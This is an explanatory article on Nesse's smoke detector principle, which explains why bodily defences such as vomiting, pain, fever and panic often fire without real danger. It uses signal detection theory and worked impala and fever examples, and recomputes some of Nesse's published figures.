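# The smoke detector principle: why good defences give many false alarms

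## What the smoke detector principle says

The smoke detector principle is an argument in evolutionary medicine, which studies why natural selection has left bodies so vulnerable to disease and suffering. The American psychiatrist Randolph Nesse proposed it to explain why protective responses such as pain, fever, vomiting and panic so often occur when no danger is present. If a response puts little burden on the body, and the threat it guards against is serious and hard to detect, a well-regulated body will respond far more often than the threat occurs. The name comes from the household smoke alarm. An alarm that reliably wakes a family for every fire will also sound when the toast burns.

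Nesse started from the puzzle of why drugs that block the body's defences mostly do patients no harm. Doctors prescribe painkillers, cough suppressants and drugs against fever and anxiety every day, although the responses these drugs suppress are protective. *Evolution and the Origins of Disease*, a 1998 *Scientific American* article by Nesse and Williams, gives coughing and pain as examples of responses that look like illness but protect against it. Coughing clears the lungs, and people who cannot cough are likely to die of pneumonia. People born without the capacity for pain usually die by early adulthood.

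Nesse's answer is that the body's settings can be right even though most of the responses they produce are unnecessary. Nesse and Williams reason that an animal wastes only a few calories if it vomits when its stomach holds no poison, but may die if it fails to vomit when there is poison. Selection therefore favours animals that vomit on slight evidence, even though they lose many meals. This also explains why the drugs are usually safe. Most responses meet no serious threat, so blocking one removes only the discomfort, but blocking a response to a real threat can be dangerous.

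Blocking a defence sometimes does harm. Herbert DuPont and Richard Hornick found that patients with *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes dysentery, stayed ill longer and were more likely to have complications if they took drugs against diarrhoea than if they took a placebo. Suppressing a cough with codeine after surgery can lead to pneumonia. *Cytokine storms, evolution and COVID-19* reports that drugs that alter the immune response in sepsis and severe viral infection have mostly failed or done harm, apart from corticosteroids in severe adult COVID-19.

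The general safety of drugs that block defences is also weaker evidence for the principle than it seems. A drug may do no harm because the alarm was false, because the body has other defences against the same threat, or because the alarm was real but the response was stronger than it needed to be. Nesse allows for the last two. *Evolutionary psychiatry*, a short introduction to the subject for psychiatrists, offers another explanation, that many ancestral dangers have become rare in the modern environment. When Nesse reviewed the matter in 2005, few trials could distinguish these explanations. He could say that doctors should not give antidiarrhoeal drugs for *Shigella*, but not whether the same held for ordinary traveller's diarrhoea.

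### History

The idea is older than its name. In the acknowledgments of *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), his fullest treatment of it, Nesse thanks the biologist Richard Alexander for comments on a 1982 draft. Nesse considers the first clear statement to be the chapter on defences in *Why We Get Sick*, his 1994 book with the evolutionary biologist George Williams. He recalls that at first he could not believe his calculations, which showed false alarms vastly outnumbering responses to real danger.

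The principle appeared in the title of a 2001 paper in the *Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences*. The 2005 paper developed it using signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding whether a faint or noisy reading contains a signal. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) is a brief summary for clinicians. It was published online in December 2018 and is usually dated 2019.

When Williams and Nesse were listing reasons why selection leaves bodies vulnerable to disease, Nesse wanted to include defences, but Williams doubted that they belonged. In 2022, in *Anxiety Disorders in Evolutionary Perspective*, Nesse partly accepted the objection. A fever is an adaptation, he now says, and does not explain a vulnerability in the way that a fast-evolving pathogen does. The list includes defences because they are unpleasant enough to be mistaken for diseases, and because their regulation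 can fail and turn them into real ones, as in chronic pain.

Nesse has repeatedly described the principle as a form of Pascal's Wager. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that a person unsure whether God exists should live as a believer, since belief requires a finite sacrifice and brings an infinite reward if God exists. In 2005 Nesse called his argument a biological version of the wager, and on his website he calls it "really just a restatement". Nesse (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, more exactly describes it as "a less grand and somewhat more practical variation". Pascal's argument works however unlikely God's existence is, provided the probability is above zero, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. But the harms that shape the body's defences are finite. Even an animal that dies loses only the offspring it would otherwise have had, so for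 every defence there is some probability of danger too low to be worth a response.

The principle describes what a well-designed system would do given certain losses from false alarms and missed threats, but it does not show that selection built any given alarm that way. The University of Basel's *Surviving in an Ambiguous World* argues that a tendency to err on the side of caution is not a single trait with a single history of selection, and that anyone who calls a particular fear an adaptation still needs evidence that the trait varied, that the variation was heritable and that selection acted on it. Johnson and colleagues (2013) likewise treat smoke alarms as an example of a general engineering principle in their account of error management theory, which applies a related argument to human judgement.

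### Defences and their cues

Nesse uses "defence" to mean a response that has drawbacks of its own but reduces the harm from some threat. Pain, cough, fever, vomiting, diarrhoea, inflammation and anxiety all qualify. A less familiar example is the fall in blood iron during a long infection. The liver holds iron back from bacteria that need it, but doctors have sometimes mistaken the low level for a deficiency and prescribed supplements.

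Some defences are always present. Skin is one, although it thickens into a callus where it is rubbed. But most of the responses Nesse discusses use energy, take time or cause discomfort, so the body produces them only when something triggers them. Someone who had never seen a mammal in the cold would have no reason to guess that it could shiver. Nesse suggests that this may help explain why many laboratory mice seem normal even though geneticists have removed whole genes. The missing genes may serve defences that the mice never need in a comfortable cage.

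A defence that is held back until needed must be triggered by a cue, which is rarely the threat itself. In Nesse's example, an impala hears a noise from behind a bush that is too loud for a mouse but not loud enough to be certainly a lion. Similarly, most food contains some molecules of toxin, so a reflex triggered by any trace would empty the stomach after every meal, while one that required a large dose would sometimes act too late. The jellyfish *Aglantha digitale*, the running example in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, detects predators by touch. Its receptors are sometimes inaccurate, so it must either use energy on a burst of fast swimming or risk staying where it is.

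Gray and Webster, in *False alarms and information transmission in grouping animals*, find that false alarms are surprisingly frequent among wild insects, amphibians, fish, mammals and birds, and that they substantially outnumber true alarms in some bird flocks. This fits the principle, though we can't tell from a high count alone whether an alarm is optimal or just poor.

### The four outcomes

On any occasion, the threat is either present or absent, and the animal either responds or does not. Let D be what the animal loses by expressing the defence once, and H the harm the defence would prevent if the threat is real. Nesse's analysis then gives four outcomes.

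| | Threat present | Threat absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Response** | Hit: cost D | False alarm: cost D |
| **No response** | Miss: cost H | Correct rejection: cost 0 |

The impala burns the same energy whether it runs from a lion or from a warthog, so the loss is D for both a hit and a false alarm. If it stays put, it loses nothing when there is no lion and H when there is one. The table applies to a defence that works completely. For a defence that works only in part, H is the harm it prevents. If vomiting would bring up half of a poison, for example, H is the damage from the whole dose minus the damage from the half that remains.

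A few terms describe how such a system performs. Suppose a woman looks at the sky each morning to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Her *threshold*, or criterion, is the degree of greyness above which she takes it. Hers is low, so she takes it at any hint of grey. Of 100 days, 20 turn out wet, so the *base rate* of rain is 20%. Her *sensitivity*, the share of real threats that get a response, is 90%, because she has the umbrella on 18 of the 20 wet days. Her *specificity*, the share of harmless occasions that get no response, is 50%, because she leaves it at home on 40 of the 80 dry days.

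We can measure her mistakes on dry days in two ways. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless occasions that set off a response. She carried the umbrella on 40 of the 80 dry days, so her rate is 50%. The *false share of alarms* is the share of responses that turn out to be unnecessary. She carried the umbrella on 58 days in total, and 40 of them were dry, so this share is 69%.

Suppose she now waits for dark cloud before taking the umbrella, and so takes it on only 12 of the wet days and 8 of the dry ones. Her false-alarm rate drops to 10% and the false share of her alarms to 40%, but she gets soaked eight times instead of twice. As long as she has only the sky to go by, moving the threshold trades one error for the other. If she goes back to her old habit and moves to a drier town, where only 10 days in 100 are wet but dry mornings look grey just as often, her false-alarm rate stays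 at 50%. The false share climbs to 83%, because 45 of her 54 umbrella days are now dry, even though her judgement hasn't changed. When Nesse says that most panic attacks or bouts of vomiting are false alarms, he means the false share. Where the threat is rare, that share can be very high even in a system that ignores nearly every harmless occasion.

### Three conditions, and what happens without them

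In a 2018 summary, Nesse presents the principle as a special case within signal detection theory. It applies when responding does little harm, failing to respond to a real threat does great harm, and it is uncertain whether a threat is present. Under those conditions, selection minimises the total harm from errors rather than their number, so a good defence may make many small errors to avoid a few fatal ones.

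The condition that fails most visibly is that a false alarm must do the animal little harm. A honeybee that stings may die of it, and most disturbances near a hive are falling branches or passing animals. In the model of colony defence in *Honeybee communication during collective defence is shaped by predation*, the more of these disturbances are harmless, the less likely a bee is to sting at first. The probability of stinging rises steeply only when other bees have released alarm pheromone, a chemical signal. The same logic applies within a single species. Semipalmated sandpipers can double their weight before migrating, and heavy birds need more energy to take off. According to The Conversation's *Why prey animals often see threats where there are none*, false alarms became less common as the birds grew heavier, although birds late in their stay may also have learned which disturbances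 to ignore.

The harm done by a response can also change from one occasion to the next. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) models an animal that must build up its energy reserves before it can breed. It gains energy when it forages and loses energy when it flees, and it dies if its reserves run out or if it forages while a predator is there. In the model, the animal should flee less readily where predators are more common, which is the opposite of what ordinary signal detection theory implies. If it runs from every rustle in a dangerous place, it will starve or have to forage later, when it is hungrier and the risk is the same. If fleeing did not reduce its reserves, the ordinary prediction would hold. A response that does little harm once may therefore be ruinous if repeated often, so it is not enough to analyse a single response.

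The harm from missing a threat does not justify many false alarms if the threat is rare enough. Nesse's example is the ban on parking beside fire hydrants. He estimates the chance that a fire engine will need a particular hydrant on a given day at less than 1 in 100,000, and suspects that the parking lost over decades is worth more than the easier access. He suggests that towns might be safer if they put parking meters beside the hydrants and gave the money to the fire department.

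The better an animal's cues distinguish danger from harmless noise, the fewer false alarms it needs for the same protection. For example, water fleas grow sharp protective helmets only if, early in development, they encounter chemicals that predators release when digesting other water fleas. Because these chemicals are good evidence of predators, water fleas should seldom grow helmets when no predators are nearby.

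## Where the threshold of an all-or-none defence should sit

Some defences, such as vomiting and panic attacks, occur in full or not at all. Nesse's 2005 paper begins with these because each episode does a roughly fixed amount of harm, so the only question is how much evidence of danger should trigger the response. Defences that vary in strength, such as fever, need a different model.

### The rule for a defence that works completely

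Let p be the probability that a lion made the noise behind the impala's bush. Running costs D either way, while staying costs H only if there is a lion, so over many such noises an impala that stays loses p × H on average. Running is the better policy when D is less than p × H. Dividing both sides by H gives the rule:

respond when p > D/H

Nesse supposes that a flight uses 300 kcal and that an attack on an animal that has not fled does harm equivalent to losing 300,000 kcal on average. D/H is then 0.001, so the impala should run whenever the chance of a lion is above one in a thousand. If the impala hears 1,000 noises that each have exactly that chance of being a lion, running from all of them uses 300,000 kcal. Ignoring all of them leads, on average, to one attack, which does the same amount of harm. If the chance is any higher, running loses less on average. In his 2018 summary, Nesse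 uses 100 calories for the response and 10,000 for the attack, which puts the threshold at 1%.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, but both must be in the same unit, and calories are a poor measure of the cost of being eaten. Nesse concedes that the cost of failing to flee is hard to estimate. It depends on the risk of predation, how much harm different degrees of exposure do, and how easily the particular animal can escape.

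Trimmer and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring every outcome as the chance of surviving to breed. The animal in their model breeds once it has ten units of energy. Suppose it has five, and predators are present on 10% of occasions. If it forages safely, it rises to six units and has a 90.43% chance of breeding. If it flees, it drops to four and has an 85.55% chance. If it forages while a predator is there, it dies. D is therefore 4.88 percentage points and H is 90.43, so the animal should flee when the chance of a predator is above 5.4%, or about 1 in 19. That threshold is 54 times higher than the one in the impala example, even though a missed predator is always fatal here, because a lost meal is a real setback to an animal that has to grow. The 1,000 to 1 ratio in the impala example is an illustration that nobody has measured.

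Nesse points out that the impala needs only a mechanism that responds more readily as danger becomes more likely, and does not have to do any arithmetic. He adopts behavioural ecology's working assumption that selection has brought such mechanisms close to their best setting, however they work.

### Defences that protect only in part

Running does not always save an impala. Let H₀ be the harm a lion does on average if the impala stays, and H₁ the harm it does on average if the impala runs. Staying now costs p × H₀ and running costs D + p × H₁. Running is better when D is less than p × (H₀ − H₁), so the rule becomes:

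respond when p > D/(H₀ − H₁)

The rule still holds when a defence prevents only part of the harm, because the denominator, H, is defined as the harm that the defence prevents. If flight prevents only half of the 300,000 kcal, the threshold doubles to 0.002. If it prevents a tenth, the threshold rises to 0.01. An animal with a poor defence should therefore need stronger evidence of a threat before using it, and an animal that can do nothing about a threat should not respond at all.

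A cue can also point to several dangers at once. Nesse's "First Law", as he called it in 2004, adds up the expected reduction in harm over all of them. Suppose there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that a rustle is a lion, in which case fleeing saves 300,000 kcal, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is a leopard, in which case fleeing saves 200,000 kcal. The expected savings are 150 and 200 kcal. Neither alone would justify a flight that uses 300 kcal, but their total of 350 kcal does.

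### Cues that overlap

The rule takes p as given, but an animal must infer it from a noise, a smell or a trace of toxin. Signal detection theory models this inference by treating each cue as a reading that varies from one occasion to the next. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces this idea to Gustav Fechner's 1860 work on how people perceive weight. Someone who repeatedly compares a 20-gram weight with an 18-gram one will occasionally feel that the lighter one is heavier. Fechner attributed such errors to random noise in the nervous system, which alters the sensation itself, rather than to guessing.

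A graph of how often the impala hears noises of each loudness would show two bell curves, one for harmless animals and one for lions. The lion curve is further to the right because lions are heavier, but the curves overlap because a careful lion can be quieter than a clumsy warthog. Discriminability, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely readings spread around their average. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the impala can't use loudness to tell lions from harmless animals, whereas at a d′ of 4 the curves barely overlap.

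The threshold is a vertical line on this graph. The impala runs from every noise to the right of the line and ignores the rest. The area under the lion curve to the right of the line is the hit rate, and the corresponding area under the harmless curve is the false-alarm rate.

Wixted uses a memory test to show why we should keep d′ and the threshold separate. Participants study 25 faces and then see them again, mixed with 25 new ones. One participant recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise 50% of the new ones. To find d′, we convert each rate into standard deviations and subtract the false-alarm figure from the hit figure. Both participants have a d′ of about 2, so their memories are equally good, even though the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%. The second is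 less accurate because they say yes more readily. In the same way, a jumpy impala may be as good as a calm one at telling lions from warthogs.

The table below shows how both rates change with the threshold, assuming that both curves have the same width. Thresholds are in standard deviations from the average harmless cue.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Hit rate, d′ = 1 | Hit rate, d′ = 2 | Hit rate, d′ = 4 |
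|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 84.1% | 99.87% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 84.1% | 97.7% | 99.997% |
| −1 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 99.87% | over 99.999% |

Plotting one of the hit-rate columns against the false-alarm rate gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For d′ = 0 the curve is a straight diagonal, because when cues are useless, becoming more willing to respond raises both rates equally. As d′ grows, the curve bows towards the top left corner, where an animal would catch every threat with no false alarms. Changing the threshold moves an animal along the curve set by the quality of its cues.

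The curve flattens towards the right. With d′ = 2, moving the threshold from 0 to −1 raises the hit rate by about 2 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 34. Whether the impala benefits depends on how large H is relative to D. With 1,000 real threats and 1,000 harmless noises, the move turns about 21 misses into hits and adds 341 false alarms. If H is 1,000 times D, the hits save more than 21,000 D and the false alarms waste 341 D, so the impala should lower its threshold. If H is only 10 times D, the hits save about 190 D, which is less than the false alarms waste, so the impala should not make the move.

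### The criterion as a likelihood ratio

To find the best threshold exactly, we need the likelihood ratio of a cue, which is the height of the threat curve at that loudness divided by the height of the harmless curve. A ratio of 5 means that a noise of that loudness is five times as probable when there is a lion as when there is none. The ratio is 1 where the curves cross. The likelihood ratio at a threshold is also the slope of the ROC curve there, which is how much the hit rate rises for each small increase in the false-alarm rate.

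The likelihood ratio connects the cue to p through odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a threat after a cue equal the odds before the cue multiplied by the cue's likelihood ratio. The odds before the cue are the threat base rate divided by the harmless base rate.

We can put the rule p > D/H in the same terms. If p is exactly D/H, the odds are D/H divided by (H − D)/H, which is D/(H − D). The impala should therefore run when the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio come to more than D/(H − D). Moving the base rates to the other side gives the criterion:

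respond when the likelihood ratio > (harmless base rate / threat base rate) × D/(H − D)

This is the rule p > D/H, restated to apply directly to the cue. Suppose lions make 10% of the noises and D/H is 0.001. The criterion is then a likelihood ratio of 9 × 1/999, or about 0.009. A noise with exactly that ratio turns the initial odds of a lion, 1 to 9, into odds of 1 to 999, a probability of 0.001.

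Trimmer and colleagues' general formula, which allows each of the four outcomes to have any value, gives the same result. Its last factor is what the animal gains by staying put when there is no danger, divided by what it gains by responding when there is. For the outcome table of a defence, those gains are D and H − D. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of a commuter choosing between cycling and driving. It assigns positive values to driving in the rain and cycling in the dry, and negative values to the two mistakes. The formula still works because it uses only the difference in value between the right and the wrong choice in each kind of weather.

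With a criterion of 0.009, the impala should run even from a noise that is a hundred times more likely to come from a harmless animal than from a lion. Lions make 10% of the noises, so the probability of a lion is already a hundred times the threshold for running before the impala takes in how loud the noise was. It should therefore run by default and stay only if the noise is very reassuring. If the base rate equals D/H, the criterion is 1, and any cue that points towards danger is enough to justify running. If the base rate is lower still, the default is to stay, and the impala should run only if the cue is positive evidence of a threat. A household smoke alarm is in this last position because fires are so rare.

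When there is no useful cue, the likelihood ratio is always 1, so the decision depends on the base rate. Nesse notes that a seatbelt is unnecessary 999 times out of 1,000. Drivers can't tell in advance which journey will be the exception, so it makes sense to wear the belt either always or never. Putting it on takes only a second, so always wearing it is the better policy. Nesse uses the fire hydrant as an example of a case where "never" is the better policy.

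### Nesse's calculations, recomputed

When both bell curves have the same width, the best threshold is d′/2 + ln(β)/d′ standard deviations to the right of the average harmless cue, where β is the right-hand side of the criterion and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is the midpoint between the curves, and the second moves the threshold left when β is below 1 and right when it is above 1.

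Nesse worked through four cases in 2005. The table sets his published figures beside values recomputed from his outcome table.

| H/D | Threat base rate | d′ | β | Threshold | Threats missed | False-alarm rate (published) | False-alarm rate (recomputed) | False share of alarms (published) | False share of alarms (recomputed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2 | 0.111 | −0.10 | 1.8% | 57.9% | 53.9% | 37% | 35% |
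| 1,000 | 50% | 2 | 0.001 | −2.45 | 0.0004% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2 | 0.009 | −1.35 | 0.04% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 89% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 4 | 0.009 | 0.82 | 0.07% | "the same" | 20.5% | 65% | 65% |

Most of the figures hold up. Three of his statements need correcting, and two of the corrections change what we should conclude.

#### "999 out of 1,000"

After deriving the impala's threshold of 0.001, Nesse writes that of 1,000 flights at this threshold, 999 will be false alarms. That is true only of noises exactly at the threshold, and the impala also runs from every louder noise, which is more likely to be a lion. Suppose it hears 1,000 faint noises, each with a 0.1% chance of being a lion, and 1,000 loud ones, each with a 20% chance. It should run from all 2,000. On average, 999 of the faint noises and 800 of the loud ones are harmless, so 1,799 of its flights, or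 90%, are false alarms. Nesse made the same inference in 2018, going from a threshold of 1% to the statement that "99% of responses will be false alarms".

These percentages are upper limits. An animal that follows the rule responds only when the chance of a threat is at least D/H, so at most 1 − D/H of its alarms can be false. In two of Nesse's cases with H/D at 1,000, the shares are 50% and 89%, below the limit of 99.9%.

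The base rate also limits the share of responses that are false alarms. If an animal responded to every cue, that share would equal the proportion of cues that are harmless, and any animal that makes good use of an informative cue will do better. So when half of all cues come from real threats, false alarms can't outnumber hits, however small the burden of the defence. Nesse writes in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that when defences impose little burden, false alarms will vastly outnumber responses to real danger. This also requires that real threats cause only a small part of the cues, because a smaller burden raises the false-alarm rate but can't raise the share of false responses above the proportion of cues that are harmless.

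#### 1/11 or 1/9

For H/D = 10 and equal base rates, Nesse gives the criterion as 1/11, but his own outcome table gives 1/9. With D = 1 and H = 10, the loss from a false alarm is 1 greater than from a correct rejection, and the loss from a miss is 10 − 1 = 9 greater than from a hit. The 11 probably comes from a sign error, because treating the loss from a hit as a gain makes the difference between a hit and a miss 10 + 1.

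Using 1/11 instead of the correct 1/9 makes little difference when H/D is 10. It sets the threshold a tenth of a standard deviation too low and raises the false-alarm rate from 53.9% to 57.9%, but the animal's average loss increases by only about 0.2%. When H/D is 1,000, the choice is between 1/1,001 and 1/999, and the difference is too small to show after rounding.

#### What better information is worth

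The last row of the table raises a more serious issue. Nesse writes that increasing d′ from 2 to 4 "improves things only a little". He says the threshold and the false-alarm rate stay the same, while the share of alarms that are false falls from 89% to 65%.

Those statements cannot all be true. If 100 of 1,000 noises come from lions, an impala with a false-alarm rate of 91.2% runs from 821 of the 900 harmless noises and, after rounding, all 100 lions, so 821 of its 921 flights, or 89%, are false. For that share to fall to 65%, the impala must run from only about 185 harmless noises, since 185 out of 285 is 65%. Running from 185 of the 900 harmless noises is a false-alarm rate of 21%. Nesse's 65% is correct, and it implies that the false-alarm rate has fallen by more than three quarters.

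β stays the same because it depends on the costs and the base rates, not on d′. But the loudness at which the likelihood ratio reaches 0.009 rises from −1.35 when the curves are 2 apart to 0.82 when they are 4 apart. With the curves 4 apart, even a noise louder than the average harmless one can be reassuring enough for the impala.

Over 1,000 noises, an impala that always ran would use 300,000 kcal. With d′ = 2 and the best possible threshold, it would lose about 288,000 kcal, counting both its flights and its rare misses, which is only 4% less. With d′ = 4, the loss falls to about 108,000 kcal. Even if it could identify every lion perfectly, it would still use 30,000 kcal running from them. Better information therefore removes most of the avoidable loss, and an impala in this position would gain far more from sharper senses than from adjusting its threshold.

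The better-informed impala misses slightly more lions, 0.07% compared with 0.04%, because it ignores more noises. If it kept its misses at 0.04%, its false-alarm rate would still fall to 26%. This agrees with what Nesse wrote in 2018, that more information allows fewer false alarms "without compromising safety".

An animal can improve d′ without sharper senses by combining readings over time. Nesse suggests that a sophisticated vomiting reflex would track how fast a toxin's concentration is rising or falling, as well as its current level. The system that regulates the stress hormone cortisol already responds to the rate of change.

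#### How far the figures depend on the curves

Nesse looked for measurements of how cues from threats and from harmless events are distributed for any biological defence, and found none. He infers that the two distributions must usually be well separated, because our defences are not triggered constantly, but that they may overlap a good deal for some kinds of anxiety. The rate of false alarms doesn't show how much they overlap, because a high rate can also result from a defence that does little harm or from a common threat.

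The shapes of the two distributions matter, as well as the distance between them. Wixted notes that ROC curves from real data often differ from those that two equally wide bell curves would produce. Applied work therefore often uses the area under the ROC curve, which measures discriminability without assuming that the distributions have a particular shape.

For a memory test with a threshold near the middle, the error may be small. Nesse's thresholds are far out in the tail, where a small change in the curve's shape makes a large difference. Suppose the loudness of lions varies 25% more than the loudness of harmless animals, and the averages are still 2 apart. A wider curve has thicker tails, so even the faintest noise could plausibly be a lion, and the likelihood ratio never falls below 0.023. In both cases with H/D = 1,000 and d′ = 2, the impala should stay only if the ratio is lower than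 that, so it should run from every noise, and its false-alarm rate is 100%. If the averages are 4 apart, the rate is 40%, instead of 21% with equal variation. Better information still helps a great deal, but we should not read the percentages in the table as predictions about any animal.

### What moves the threshold, and by how much

The ratio of H to D, the base rate of the threat, and d′ determine the threshold. The next table starts from Nesse's third case and changes one of these quantities at a time.

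| Change | Threshold | Threats missed | False-alarm rate | False share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (H/D = 1,000, threat base rate 10%, d′ = 2) | −1.35 | 0.04% | 91.2% | 89% |
| H/D = 500 | −1.01 | 0.13% | 84.3% | 88% |
| H/D = 100 | −0.20 | 1.4% | 57.9% | 84% |
| H/D = 10 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 63% |
| Threat base rate 50% | −2.45 | 0.0004% | 99.3% | 50% |
| Threat base rate 1% | −0.16 | 1.6% | 56.2% | 98% |
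| d′ = 1 | −4.21 | under 0.0001% | over 99.99% | 90% |
| d′ = 4 | 0.82 | 0.07% | 20.5% | 65% |

The threshold depends on the logarithm of β, so for a given d′, multiplying β by the same factor always moves the threshold by the same amount. Multiplying β by ten raises the threshold by 2.3/d′ standard deviations, which is 1.15 when d′ is 2 and 0.58 when d′ is 4. Doubling β raises it by 0.35 when d′ is 2. A rough estimate of how much harm each error does is therefore often enough to set the threshold well. If an animal's threshold is set for twice the true harm, it will be off by about a third of a standard deviation when d′ is 2, and by half that when d′ is 4.

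The harm and the base rate enter β in nearly the same way, so a threat that is ten times rarer raises the threshold about as much as a harm that is ten times smaller. Both changes make the animal less jumpy, but they move the false share of its alarms in opposite directions. That share falls slightly when the harm drops from 1,000 D to 100 D, but rises from 89% to 98% when the base rate drops from 10% to 1%, because so few real threats remain. An observer who knew only that nearly all of an animal's alarms were false could not tell whether its threshold was high or low.

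When d′ is 1, the animal responds to practically everything. The cue is too weak to outweigh a 10% chance of disaster, so the animal would do almost as well if it ignored the cue and always responded.

People move their thresholds when the base rate changes. In two experiments reported in *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, volunteers tried to detect a barely perceptible touch. In one experiment, 43 people were told how likely the touch was at the start of each block of 12 trials. In the other, 39 people were told before every trial. Both groups lowered their criterion by 0.21 on average when they expected the touch to be likely, which raised the hit rate in the first group by about 7 percentage points. Signal detection theory predicts a shift in this direction. But these people had been told the odds and had nothing to fear from a miss, so the experiments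 are only indirect evidence about how an evolved defence would adjust.

For an animal that faces the same danger repeatedly, a higher base rate of predators can mean that it should flee less readily, because every flight uses up reserves. When Trimmer and colleagues added an unavoidable risk of death, such as disease, they found that the animal should flee more readily as predators go from very rare to fairly common, as the standard criterion implies, but less readily once they are very common. If a dangerous period is likely to end soon, the animal does best to flee at slight evidence and feed later, but if the danger is likely to persist, it should keep feeding unless the evidence is stronger.

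## How strong a graded defence should be, and what fever shows

A fever can be one degree or three, a cough can come twice an hour or twice a minute, and pain can range from a twinge to agony. For graded defences like these, the main question is how strong the response should be, which the D/H threshold does not determine.

### The best level of defence

Nesse assumes that the first increments of a graded defence usually do the most good. Coughing twice an hour may do a lot to relieve a bronchial infection, but coughing four times an hour uses twice as much energy and is unlikely to help twice as much. Similarly, a little pain is enough to stop someone putting weight on a sprained ankle, and pain that is twice as disabling will not protect the ankle twice as well.

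The defence should therefore get stronger as long as each increase prevents more harm than it causes. Nesse called this his Second Law in 2004. D and H now both grow with the level of the defence, L, and the best level is where a small increase in L adds equally to both.

In Nesse's worked example, a defence at level L has a cost, D, of 0.05L, and the harm that still gets through is 1/(L + 0.1). With no defence, the harm is 10. Going from level 1 to level 2 removes 0.43 of harm and adds only 0.05 to D, but going from level 7 to level 8 adds the same 0.05 and removes only 0.02 of harm. The best level is where harm falls as fast as D rises. Harm falls at a rate of 1/(L + 0.1)², which equals 0.05 when L + 0.1 is the square root of 20, so the best level is about 4.4.

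| Level of defence (L) | Cost of the defence (D) | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.37 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 4.37 (best) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 7.37 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

At the best level in this example, the cost of the defence almost exactly equals the remaining harm, but only because of the particular formula used. In a second version, Nesse adds a fixed cost of 1 for having the defence at all. The best level is still 4.4, because the fixed cost is the same at every level, but the total cost of the defence is now 1.22, more than five times the remaining harm. A patient might well think the defence worse than the disease, although the harm would be 10 without it.

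Nesse describes the remaining harm as falling exponentially, but in his formula it falls more slowly. If the harm started at 10 and fell exponentially, by 63% with each unit of defence, the best level of defence would be 5.3. The defence would then cost about five times the remaining harm, even without a fixed cost.

The example also assumes that the threat is certainly present. If its probability is p, the average remaining harm is p/(L + 0.1), and the best level is √(20p) − 0.1. The best level is 1.3 for a 10% chance of a threat, 0.35 for a 1% chance, and zero for any chance below 1 in 2,000. Unlike an all-or-none defence, a graded one can start faintly and strengthen as the evidence does, so its false alarms do much less harm.

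### Aiming high, and when to aim low

A body with limited information will often miss the best level of defence. In Nesse's example, a response 3 units too weak adds 0.31 to the total, while one 3 units too strong adds only 0.06. This is because the remaining harm rises steeply as the defence gets weaker, while the burden of the defence rises gently as it gets stronger. Nesse concludes that selection will favour responses somewhat stronger than the best level.

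Suppose the response always lands 3 units above or below its target, with equal chances. Aiming at 4.4 gives an average total of 0.63, while the best target, 6.3, gives 0.52. A well-designed system of this kind would therefore respond, on average, over 40% more strongly than the threat required. Nesse uses this surplus to help explain why drugs can so often relieve symptoms safely.

For some defences, the worst outcome comes from too strong a response. The harm from a fever rises gradually up to the temperature at which seizures become likely, and then steeply. Severe diarrhoea may clear an infection better than mild diarrhoea, but it can kill through loss of fluid. Suppose that, in the example, any level above 7 causes a seizure that adds a further 5 units of harm. A system that misses by 3 units in either direction should now aim at 4.0, because any target between 4 and 10 would cause a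 seizure half the time. That is lower than the best target for a system that never missed. So the model does not imply that every graded defence should be excessive, because the best level depends on what happens at both extremes.

### What fever costs and what heat does to microbes

In a fever, the brain region that acts as the body's thermostat, the hypothalamus, switches to a higher setting, and the body produces and conserves heat until it reaches that temperature. *Modelling the Efficacy of Febrile Heating in Infected Endotherms* (2021), a theoretical paper from the University of Oxford, estimates that this takes extra energy equal to 10–30% of the basal metabolic rate, the rate at which a body uses energy at rest. According to *Permissive versus restrictive temperature thresholds in critically ill children with fever*, the report of a pilot trial, oxygen consumption rises by about 10%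 for each degree of increase in body temperature.

The Oxford paper treats the energy needed as proportional to the rise in temperature, which matches the straight cost line in Nesse's example. Microbes respond differently. Their growth slows a little just above their best temperature and then collapses. The paper fitted growth curves to the known temperature limits of two gut bacteria, *Shigella dysenteriae* and *E. coli*, with these results:

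| Body temperature | Growth rate of *S. dysenteriae* | Growth rate of *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|
| 37°C | 100% | 100% |
| 38°C | 94% | 99% |
| 39°C | 60% | 94% |
| 40°C | 0% | 85% |

These figures fit Nesse's assumption that the first increments help most, if the benefit is counted in bacteria. The first degree slows *Shigella* by only 6% and the third stops it altogether, but small differences in growth rate compound. Bacteria that would double 20 times at 37°C double 18.8 times at 38°C, which leaves fewer than half as many. At 39°C they double 12 times, which leaves 1/256 as many. By the same calculation, *E. coli* at 40°C would reach an eighth of its normal numbers, so even a modest slowing could matter early in an infection, before anything else has limited the bacteria's growth.

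Fever may not work through heat itself, however, and the paper sets out several alternatives. A higher temperature may help mainly by stimulating the immune system, although heating the whole body seems a wasteful way to do what a single signalling protein could do. Or fever may have stopped being useful as microbes adapted to it, and persist because any individual that lost it would be worse off. The evidence from mammals doesn't settle the matter, because fever improved survival in some of the animal studies the paper cites and reduced it in others.

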